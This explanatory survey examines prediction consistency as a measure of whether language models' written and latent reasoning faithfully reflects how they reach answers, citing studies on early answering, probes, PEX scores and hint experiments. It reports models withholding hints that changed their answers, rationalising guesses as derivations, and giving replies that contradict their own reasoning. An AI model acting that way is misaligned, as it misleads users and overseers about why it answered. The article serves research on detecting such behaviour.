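# Prediction consistency as a measure of faithfulness in the written and latent reasoning of language models

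## What is prediction consistency, and why might it reveal faithfulness?

Prediction consistency is the rate at which a language model's predictions agree with something that should match them, such as the explanation the model gives, the answer it gives when it has less room to reason, information that researchers read out of its internal states, or the answer its reasoning implies for a slightly different question. Researchers measure it because language models now produce reasoning along with their answers, and people who rely on those answers have reason to ask whether the reasoning contributed to them.

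A high rate of agreement can count for or against faithfulness, depending on what the researchers compared. If a model's explanation supports its answer, that is modest evidence that the explanation is faithful. But if the model gives the same answer before and after a page of reasoning, that counts against the reasoning's faithfulness, because the reasoning didn't change the answer.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and rationalisation

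An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Because the judge takes the explanation to be the model's real grounds, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to have.

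An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no role in the model's output.

A rationalisation is a justification produced for an answer that was reached without it. Whether an explanation is a rationalisation depends partly on whether the model writes it before or after the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. In a predict-then-explain system, the model generates the explanation from the question and the answer, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer, although it may still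 describe the cause correctly. In an explain-then-predict system, the reasoning comes first, so the model can use it to reach the answer, but it may not do so.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put this in terms of two routes from prompt to answer. One runs through the written reasoning and the other goes around it. They ask three things of faithful reasoning:

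- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer. Formally, the uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: once one has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning differs from rationalisation in that the model needs it to reach its answer. A passage can contain everything needed to reach the answer, and agree with it every time, even when the model takes the answer straight from the prompt. Jia and colleagues describe a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. Establishing that the model needed its reasoning therefore takes an experiment, because reading transcripts isn't enough.

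The simplest test of an explanation would be to compare it with the model's true reasons, but no one has a list of those. A bank that uses a printed scorecard can point to the line that led it to reject an application. Engineers can record all of the billions of multiplications and additions behind a large language model's output, but none is labelled as a reason. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot solve this problem, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Checking whether the model's answers are correct does not solve it either, since a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, reports that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Sun's thesis, six years after Jacovi and Goldberg, still treats the lack of an observable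 ground truth as the central obstacle.

One way around the obstacle is to create a ground truth. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) planted different false facts in two copies of a model. For example, both copies deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because of a planted fact that the capital is Berlin and the other because of a planted fact that it is London. An explanation that cites Berlin is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. The study tested seven faithfulness metrics on four tasks of this kind, and all seven often failed to beat a random baseline.

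One counterexample shows that an explanation method is not always faithful, but proving that it always is would require checking an enormous range of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Prediction consistency suits that view because it is a rate, and because researchers learn more from frequent failures than from frequent successes.

### Written reasoning and three kinds of latent reasoning

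A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it converts the text so far into hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, and uses the last one to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) quotes an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that many experiments use. A candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from 1:00 to 5:00. The written solution first works out that the candle burns for 5 − 1 = 4 hours, then that it melts by 2 × 4 = 8 centimetres. Each intermediate result appears in the text, where a person can read it.

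Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that stays in the hidden states. In Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. A special marker after the question starts this latent mode, and another ends it and returns the model to ordinary text. Training begins with written reasoning, and at stage *k* latent states replace the first *k* written steps, until no written steps remain. The training objective scores only the remaining text, so latent states need not carry the same content as the steps they replaced. Hao and colleagues mostly used a fixed number of latent states, which worked about as well as letting the model determine when to stop.

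*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removes the training stages and trains a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the reasoning and the answer, while the student produces six latent states and then the answer. A further training term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the written steps have influenced the teacher's hidden states, so a student that matches them has to get the same information from its latent states. Shen and colleagues left the final written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. With the small model GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning, 34.1% for Coconut and 19.1% for a model that answered immediately.

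These experiments use small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for instance, studies both designs on GPT-2 and on models of roughly one and four billion parameters.

A looped model runs its input through the same stack of layers several times, rather than once as an ordinary model does. Each pass uses the same weights and starts from the hidden states that the previous pass produced. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of looped models called Ouro. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers. They trained it with up to four passes, and a small component called an exit gate estimates after each pass whether to stop.

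Intermediate answers are easier to get from some designs than from others. Ouro's output layer can turn the hidden state after any pass into a prediction. Coconut and CODI give an answer only when latent mode ends, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, insert the closing marker early to force the model to answer sooner.

### Five comparisons on one loan decision

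Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and its policy is to refuse anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40% of income. An applicant earns 4,000 a month and repays 1,800. The model writes that 1,800 is 45% of 4,000, that this is over the limit, and that the answer is "refuse". The reasoning is correct, but the bank cannot see whether the model refused because of the debts or because of the applicant's postcode.

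The most direct check is to have a reader, or a second model, look at the explanation alone, work out which decision it supports, and compare that with the model's answer. Here the explanation supports refusal, so the two agree. An explanation that argues for approval can hardly have led to a refusal, so frequent mismatches are serious evidence against the explanations. High agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model influenced by postcodes can still write a sound paragraph about debt, especially if it has already given its answer.

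High agreement counts against faithfulness, rather than for it, when researchers compare the final answer with one given after less reasoning. In early answering, they stop the reasoning part-way, force an answer, and check it against the answer after full reasoning. If the model answers "refuse" before it has written anything about debts, and "refuse" again at the end, the written reasoning did not change its decision. Zaman and Srivastava therefore treat an explanation as unfaithful if cutting it short leaves the prediction unchanged. Zhu and colleagues similarly interpret *disagreement* between Ouro's passes as a sign that the model is really working something out.

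This evidence is weaker than it may look. Working out that 1,800 is 45% of 4,000 is easy, and a model might do it within its hidden states, then write an accurate account that wasn't needed to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that models can continue to write long after they have settled on an answer, but that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't perform well without it. An unchanged answer on an easy application is therefore a reason to suspect unfaithfulness, but far from proof of it.

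Researchers can also compare the answer with what they read from the hidden states, either by using a probe (a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information, such as the coming answer) or by translating the states into words. What high agreement implies about faithfulness depends on what they read and when. If a probe finds "refuse" before the reasoning starts, that suggests the answer was already settled, which is evidence against the reasoning's faithfulness. If the states partway through translate to "45", that supports the written account, because the model does seem to have computed the figure. If a probe finds "refuse" in the last state, that shows little, because the output layer is about to turn that state into the word.

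In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) use a model's hidden states to check its explanations. In their example, the model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film *Persona*, so they look for information about Bergman in the hidden states that led to the answer. Finding it would support the explanation, though a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

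A more demanding test changes the question and compares the model's new answer with the one its earlier reasoning implies. If the applicant's repayments fall from 1,800 to 1,200, they come to 30% of income, and the reasoning the model gave for its refusal now implies approval. A model that refused because of the applicant's postcode will still refuse. High agreement between the new answers and the implied ones is evidence of faithfulness. It is stronger evidence than a match between explanation and answer on the original application, because the answer has to change in the way the reasoning predicts.

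Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write such requirements as f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where f is the model, x the question, g the edit to the question, and g′ the change that the edit should make to the answer. For an edit that should make no difference, such as a new postcode, the requirement becomes f(g(x)) = f(x). Researchers need both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not, because a model that refused everybody would pass every postcode test but fail when lower debts should change its answer.

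Editing the question is an intervention, which Wang and colleagues formally distinguish from checking finished reasoning for consistency. But it is still a test of outputs, and Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests establish only self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

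Finally, researchers can compare the answer with repeated samples. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same application can produce different answers on different runs. If nineteen of twenty runs end in refusal, the decision is stable. High agreement is not evidence for or against faithfulness, because a model that follows the debt rule and a model that reacts to postcodes can be equally stable.

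Repeated samples are useful mainly as a baseline for the other comparisons. Suppose that two complete runs on the same application agree 85% of the time, and that an early answer also agrees with the final answer 85% of the time. Randomness alone could explain the 15% of cases where the early and final answers differ, so those cases don't show that the later reasoning revised the decision.

### Why a raw rate needs a baseline

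Two sets of answers can agree often without having anything to do with each other. On a yes/no task, let one set contain "yes" with frequency p and the other with frequency q. If the sets are unrelated, both answers are "yes" with probability pq and both are "no" with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Chance agreement is the sum:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose 80% of the answers in both sets are yes. Then chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so unrelated answers would match on 68% of items. Chance agreement would be 50% if half the answers in both sets were yes, and 90.5% if 95% were.

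An observed rate of 70% is therefore almost uninformative in the 80% case and fairly informative in the 50% case. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts chance agreement from the observed rate and divides the difference by its maximum possible value. It gives (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.06, in the 80% case and (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.40, in the 50% case.

Ignoring the baseline can make a model look more or less faithful than it is, because a high match suggests faithfulness in some comparisons and unfaithfulness in others. If the bank's model refuses most applicants, its explanations will match its decisions more often by chance, so the explanations will look more faithful than they are. Its early answers will also match its final answers more often by chance, so its reasoning will look more like rationalisation than it is.

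Simulatability, which measures how well an observer can predict the model's answers with the help of its explanations, needs a different baseline. Zaman and Srivastava score it as the gain over the observer's accuracy without the explanations. An observer who sees only the loan applications might predict 80% of decisions correctly by guessing "refuse" every time. If adding the explanations raises that to 83%, the score is three percentage points.

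Text read from hidden states presents a similar problem, because a permissive enough search will find matches by chance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translate each latent state into its ten most likely tokens and look among them for the steps of a correct solution. To measure how many matches occur by chance, they also search for the solutions to other problems that take the same number of steps. If those solutions turn up about as often as the correct one, a match is not evidence that the model followed the correct steps.

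## Does a model's explanation support the answer it gave?

In the loan example, the most direct check was to compare the decision an explanation supports with the decision the model made. Researchers have measured that kind of agreement in several ways. In early studies, they looked only for signs that the answer and the explanation had a common origin.

### Early tests for a common origin

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, to produce an answer and an explanation together. They used two datasets with human-written explanations. CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. E-SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts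 it or does neither.

One established way to make explanations faithful was to use two models, one to write an explanation and the other to pick the answer from that explanation without seeing the question. This worked poorly on CoS-E because good explanations often leave out information already in the question. Even with human-written explanations, a model that saw only the explanation and the answer choices scored 68.6% on the five-choice version, compared with 80.8% for a model that also saw the question.

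A single model that produces both the answer and the explanation avoids this problem, but it might learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two unrelated skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for this.

The test for *robustness equivalence* adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If noise ruins the explanation but not the answer, or the reverse, the two can't be closely connected. On CoS-E, both held up until the noise variance reached about 15, and both had broken down by 20. On the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to 15. At 20 it gave no usable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

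The test for *feature importance agreement* checks whether the same input words matter to both outputs. The researchers ranked the words by how much a tiny change to each would affect the answer, and ranked them again by the effect on the explanation. They then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words, retrained the model, and compared the damage with that from masking random words. Masking the words that mattered most to the answer hurt the explanations more than random masking did, and masking those that mattered most to the explanation hurt the answers more. (CC-SHAP, a later measure from Parcalabescu and Frank, also compares what the input words contribute to each output.)

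T5 passed both tests on every dataset, but Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Even if answering and explaining were unrelated skills, both would fail if the input were garbled enough, and both would probably depend on the most informative words. The tests also don't check which answer the explanation supports. The researchers scored explanations by how much they helped another model find the correct answer, so an explanation that accurately supported a wrong answer would have lowered the score.

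### How far an explanation moves the answer

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measure how well an explanation supports the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In one example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is truthful and then why the same review is deceptive. It cites the review's positive language both times, so that evidence gives no reason to prefer either answer.

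Their score, PEX (short for prediction-explanation consistency), starts from that idea. Let q be the question, a the model's answer, ¬a the opposite answer, e the explanation, and M the probability that the model assigns. The score compares how likely the model is to write e when it is justifying a with how likely it is to write e when justifying ¬a:

C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a) ]

Bayes' rule gives M(e | q, a) = M(a | q, e) × M(e | q) / M(a | q), and the same holds with ¬a in place of a. Dividing one by the other cancels M(e | q). If O stands for the odds of the answer, meaning the probability of a divided by the probability of ¬a, this leaves:

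C(e) = log O(a | q, e) − log O(a | q)

Zhao and Daumé measure consistency as the log-odds of the answer when the model sees the explanation, minus the log-odds when it doesn't. They use this version because the probability of a whole passage is hard to estimate and varies with its length. They insert the explanation into the prompt as an "analysis" of the review, calculate the log-odds from the model's probabilities for "truthful" and "deceptive", and subtract the log-odds when the model sees only the review. They count scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

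Suppose a model is 95% sure that a review is deceptive, which is odds of 19 to 1. After reading its own explanation, it is 90% sure, or 9 to 1. The score is ln 9 − ln 19, or about −0.75, so the explanation counts as inconsistent even though the model still strongly favours its original answer. A negative score therefore means that the explanation made the model less confident in its answer, but the explanation may not contradict that answer.

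The threshold for consistency also depends on the model's starting point. To score above 2, a model that starts at 95% must rise above 99.3%, while one that starts at 60% only has to reach about 92%.

Zhao and Daumé tested three models, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, on genuine and fake reviews: 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. Without further training the models did little better than guessing, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to detect fakes, which raised their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed fakes against false alarms) to between 93% and 94%. Scores were negative for 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's.

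Many of these explanations lowered the model's confidence by more than a few percentage points. Mistral's mean score on the hotel reviews was −5.6, which would lower a model's confidence in its answer from 95% to about 7%. But the same score would lower 99.9% confidence to only 79%, and fine-tuned classifiers are often that confident to begin with.

The fine-tuning may also have lowered the scores. The models learned to classify reviews without an explanation in the prompt, so adding one made the prompt unfamiliar, and any unfamiliar text might reduce a model's confidence. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from their content.

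The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé tried three wordings and describe the scores as relatively robust, with mostly moderate rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between wordings. For Mistral, one pair of wordings had a correlation of only about 0.27, which means they put a given pair of explanations in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

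### Training for a better score

Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to write explanations with higher PEX scores. For each review in the training set, they sampled 80 explanations of the model's answer and ranked them by PEX. They paired explanations from the top of the ranking with explanations from the bottom and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other.

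To test whether the new explanations were more faithful as well as more consistent, the researchers measured a form of simulatability. They trained student models to imitate the original model from 10 or 20 reviews, each labelled with the original model's prediction. Some students also received the explanations during training. The researchers then gave every student new reviews without explanations and scored how well it predicted the original model's answers.

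| Model and reviews | Mean PEX before → after preference training | Student F1, predictions only | Student F1, with original explanations | Student F1, with preference-trained explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TripAdvisor | −5.6 → −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, TripAdvisor | −3.9 → 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, TripAdvisor | 1.3 → 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, Amazon | −6.5 → −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
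| Llama-2, Amazon | −4.4 → −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, Amazon | −1.7 → 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

PEX rose in all six cases. Zhao and Daumé report gains of 43.1% to 292.3%, but these percentages are relative to the size of the starting score. The 292.3% gain is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1 on the hotel reviews, a smaller absolute increase than Llama-2's rise from −3.9 to 2.7. Mean PEX was still negative after training in three cases.

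Students also did better with the preference-trained explanations than with the original ones, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. This is the best evidence in the study that a higher PEX score goes with greater faithfulness, because the students never saw an explanation of the reviews they were tested on. But the original models classified about 93% to 94% of the validation reviews correctly, so anything that taught a student to spot fake reviews would also have helped it predict the original model's answers. The preference-trained explanations may have taught students more about detecting fakes without describing more accurately how the original model detected them.

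A model's PEX score was also a poor guide to how much its explanations helped. On the hotel reviews, Mistral's original explanations had the lowest mean score but gave students the largest gain, 10.7 points. On the Amazon reviews, the largest gain was 7.7 points, from Yi-1.5's original explanations, which had the highest mean score.

### Explanations written without sight of the answer

In the spam experiments, the model had the answer it was asked to justify in its context. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) instead give the model a question followed by a command either to answer or to explain, and the model generates each output without access to the other. If the two agree, the model can't simply have fitted its explanation to an answer it had already written.

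The researchers trained five language models to imitate three simple classifiers whose workings they knew. The first was a logistic regression, which multiplies eight input numbers by fixed weights and checks whether the total is above zero. The second was a decision tree with seven levels of yes/no comparisons. The third was a smaller tree, written out in English, that approves or rejects mortgage applications based on details such as income and loan size. Each explanation goes through the classifier's steps and ends with a class, so a program can check whether that class matches the model's answer. The alignment rate is the share of test inputs on which the two match.

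The researchers compared four set-ups. In separate training, one copy of a model learns to answer and another learns to explain. In joint training, one copy learns both. With in-context learning, the model isn't trained on the particular classifier and has to work from examples in its prompt. In joint training with reasoning, the model first writes a short coded sequence of intermediate decisions, and then uses it for both the answer and the explanation. These are the ranges across the five models on the seven-level tree:

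| Set-up | Answer accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Alignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 49.0–53.5% | 67.0–70.0% | 48.5–56.5% |
| Separate training | 47.5–56.5% | 95.5–100% | 48.0–58.0% |
| Joint training | 45.0–52.0% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Joint training with reasoning | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |

Without reasoning, the models explained far better than they answered. They could work through the tree one comparison at a time in an explanation, but had to produce a direct answer in one step. Training one model on both tasks didn't help, so sharing weights was not enough to make the answers follow the explanations.

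The low alignment rates in the two middle rows add almost no information to the accuracy figures. On a task with two classes, an answer matches a correct explanation exactly when the answer is also correct. Alignment and answer accuracy can therefore differ only on inputs where the explanation is wrong. If explanations are right 98.5% of the time, the two figures can't be more than 1.5 percentage points apart. With separate training, the explanations from Zephyr, one of the five models, were always right, so its alignment rate and answer accuracy were both 56.5%.

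The same thing happened on the mortgage tree, where the questions were easier. Without reasoning, alignment was between 82% and 87.5%, and answer accuracy was between 81% and 86.5%. The models were just better at getting the mortgage decisions right, so the higher alignment doesn't show that their explanations were more faithful than those for the abstract tree.

The results with reasoning on the seven-level tree are more informative because the models made many mistakes. Llama 3 8B was right 74.5% of the time in both its answers and its explanations. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the answers and explanations would have agreed on 0.745² + 0.255², or about 62%, of inputs. They agreed on every input, so the explanation was wrong exactly when the answer was. Agreement was also perfect on the mortgage tree, but 97% to 100% of the answers there were right, so there were few shared mistakes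 to count as evidence.

Cahlik and colleagues think the models copied both the explanation and the answer from the reasoning sequence. In support of this, when they randomly flipped decisions in Llama's reasoning, almost all of the changes also appeared in its explanations and answers. This doesn't show that the answer depended on each step of the explanation. The reasoning sequence ends with the final class, which the researchers also flipped, so the model could have copied its answer from that last entry without using the rest.

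### Does training for agreement make explanations more faithful?

Few real tasks have explanations that a program can check, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* for models that decide whether an image makes a persuasive case for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Their measure, rationale-to-decision consistency, is the share of cases in which GPT-5 judges that the model's decision can be derived from the explanation it wrote beforehand. GPT-5 was reliable at this, with a balanced accuracy of 99.6% on a sample that three people had labelled.

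Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on explanations written by larger ones. The larger models were given the correct label and asked to justify it, and the small models learned to write a similar explanation followed by the label. This training raised average consistency from 90.3% to 99.1%. Gemma and LLaVA improved most, from about 84% to more than 99%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised the average to just 91.8%, since the reward didn't depend on the explanation. One model trained this way wrote an explanation of why an image was persuasive but gave the correct answer, "No".

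This rise would be expected because nearly every explanation in the training data supports its label. A model can learn that pattern and score close to 100% either by basing its answer on its explanation, which would be faithful, or by choosing an answer from the image and writing an explanation to fit it, which would be rationalisation.

To separate the two, Lee and colleagues edited the images. GPT-5 turned each explanation into an instruction to weaken the visual evidence it cited, and an image-editing model carried out the instruction. If the tested model had relied on that evidence, it should have become less confident in its original answer. Confidence fell in 75.1% of cases before the fine-tuning on explanations and in 65.7% afterwards. Gemma was the exception, with the share of cases rising from 63.4% to 69.3%.

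The researchers also made irrelevant edits as a control, and these too had less effect after training, so the earlier figures alone may overstate any loss of faithfulness. Averaged over the four models, an irrelevant edit lowered confidence in 54.4% of cases before training and 46.7% after. The gap between relevant and irrelevant edits therefore went from about 21 points to about 19. Consistency rose by nearly nine points, while the models' reliance on the evidence they cited seems to have stayed about the same or fallen slightly. These results give no sign that the extra consistency made the explanations more faithful.

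Because the larger models were given the label in advance, their explanations might themselves have been rationalisations. Lee and colleagues tested this by having the same models predict the label and explain it unaided, then comparing the two sets of explanations where the prediction was correct. The explanations were 91.6% similar on average, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Giving the larger models the label therefore made little difference to what they wrote, though that would also be true if they rationalised in both conditions.

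### Comparing internal reasoning with the final explanation

Many recent models write a long passage of internal reasoning, which users may not see, and then a reply that usually contains a shorter justification. Either text could count as the model's explanation, so researchers can check whether each one supports the answer and whether the two agree.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, used GPT-4.1-mini to look for three kinds of mismatch in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters:

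- Self-disagreement: the reasoning arrives at one answer and the reply gives another. In one example, the reasoning settles on 70 and the final answer is 777.
- Post-hoc rationalisation: the answers match, but the justification in the reply differs from the reasoning. For example, a model guesses in its reasoning and then presents the guess as the result of a derivation.
- Withholding: a hint or a change of setting influenced the answer, and neither text mentions it.

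Self-disagreement exceeded 30% in the two smallest models, and rationalisation was common in all the models. Yang and colleagues scored only cases in which a hint or a new setting had already changed the model's answer, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. The judge may also have overcounted rationalisation, because before deciding whether a model had guessed and then covered up the guess, it read instructions describing how a model might do so.

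Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, gave their judge a narrower task. It read the reasoning without the question or the correct answer and reported which option the reasoning reached. They then compared that option with the one in the reply. They asked models multiple-choice questions and challenged them eight times with remarks such as "Are you sure?", offering no new evidence. In one exchange about where tonsillar tissue is found, Qwen3-32B reconsidered the question in its reasoning and again reached C, the correct option, but gave D in its reply.

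When Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still supported the right answer in 50.7% of cases on a general-knowledge dataset and 50.0% on a harder academic one. With thinking mode turned off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. The researchers used GPT-4o as a second judge on a sample of these mismatches. Its verdict matched the first judge's in 86% of cases and differed in 1%, and it reached no verdict in the other 13%.

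The 50% figure covers only the cases where the model switched to a wrong answer. On the general-knowledge questions, the model did this 12.0% of the time with thinking on and 30.1% with it off. Because there were few switches, the 95% confidence interval around 50.7% is wide, from 39% to 62%. Still, when the reasoning settles on C and the model answers D, the reasoning can't fully explain the answer.

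A reply can also give the same answer as the reasoning but leave out why the model chose it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In 0.5% of all the cases, such words appeared in the reply but not in the reasoning.

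Hint words appeared in 87.8% of the reasoning passages and 32.8% of the replies. If the two texts had been unrelated, Young's calculation implies that hint words would have appeared only in the reasoning in 59.0% of cases, slightly more than the observed 55.4%. Hint words appeared in both texts or in neither in 44.1% of cases, compared with 37.0% expected by chance, for a Cohen's kappa of about 0.11. Kappa is low mainly because hint words were much more common in the reasoning than in the replies. The two texts were still clearly related, since replies contained hint words in 36.9% of cases where the reasoning did and in only 3.7% of cases where it didn't.

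The keyword search may account for part of the difference between the texts. Words on the list such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, and are more likely to do so in a passage of several thousand tokens than in a short reply. A judge that read both texts could tell whether these words acknowledged the hint or appeared by coincidence.

These comparisons do not settle whether a model's internal reasoning or the explanation in its reply is the better guide to the model. The internal reasoning comes first and is more detailed, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for the Qwen 3 family, the explanations in the replies were better at helping an observer predict the model's behaviour, as measured by Normalized Simulatability Gain.

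## Does written reasoning change the answer, or was the answer already settled?

Even when the written reasoning supports the answer, it may not have changed the answer. To test whether it did, researchers interrupt the reasoning and ask for the answer early, or look for the answer in the model's hidden states before the model writes anything.

### Stopping the reasoning part-way

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to find out how often reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model produces it after its conclusion is fixed. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote 100 samples of reasoning, mostly three to six sentences long, and then chose the most likely answer.

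The researchers then removed all of the reasoning from each sample and asked the model for an answer. They restored the reasoning one sentence at a time, starting from the first, and asked again after each addition. Each time, they checked whether the answer matched the one the model gave after its complete reasoning.

An agreement curve plots the match rate against the share of the reasoning that the model saw, and reaches 100% when the model saw all of it. If the curve starts high, the reasoning rarely changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues summarised each curve by the area above it. For example, if the reasoning has four sentences, the match rate might be 40% when the model sees none of them, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as each sentence is added. Joining these points with straight lines leaves 35% of the area above the curve, a score of 0.35. A model that gave its final answer from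 the start every time would score 0.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
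| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on each of the three science sets.

Part of this pattern follows from the accuracy figures. A model that is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning must give the same answer both ways on at least 92% of the questions. On ARC Easy, the reasoning could therefore change very few answers, whether or not the model was using it. On AQuA, the model was right only 28% of the time without reasoning, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so many of its early answers were probably little better than guesses.

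Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. On LogiQA it raised accuracy by one point, yet the area over the curve was the second largest of the eight tasks. The reasoning must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, a comparison that *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-analysed with a normalised score.

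### When the answer appears in longer reasoning

Current reasoning models write far more than six sentences, so researchers can interrupt them at more points. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) from unfinished reasoning. They forced the models to answer early, trained probes on their hidden states, and used another language model as a monitor to identify which answer, if any, the text had reached so far.

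On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the forced answers and the probes were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the monitor became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero between the two rates means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the hidden states did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

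Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU reasoning performative because the model kept writing as though it were undecided after its answer was already predictable. That word may be too strong for some of the reasoning, since a model that recalls an answer at once may still explain it accurately. The researchers also found that the model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's confidence shifted a lot. Those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question, although results were mixed on whether the shifts happened at the same moments as the backtracking.

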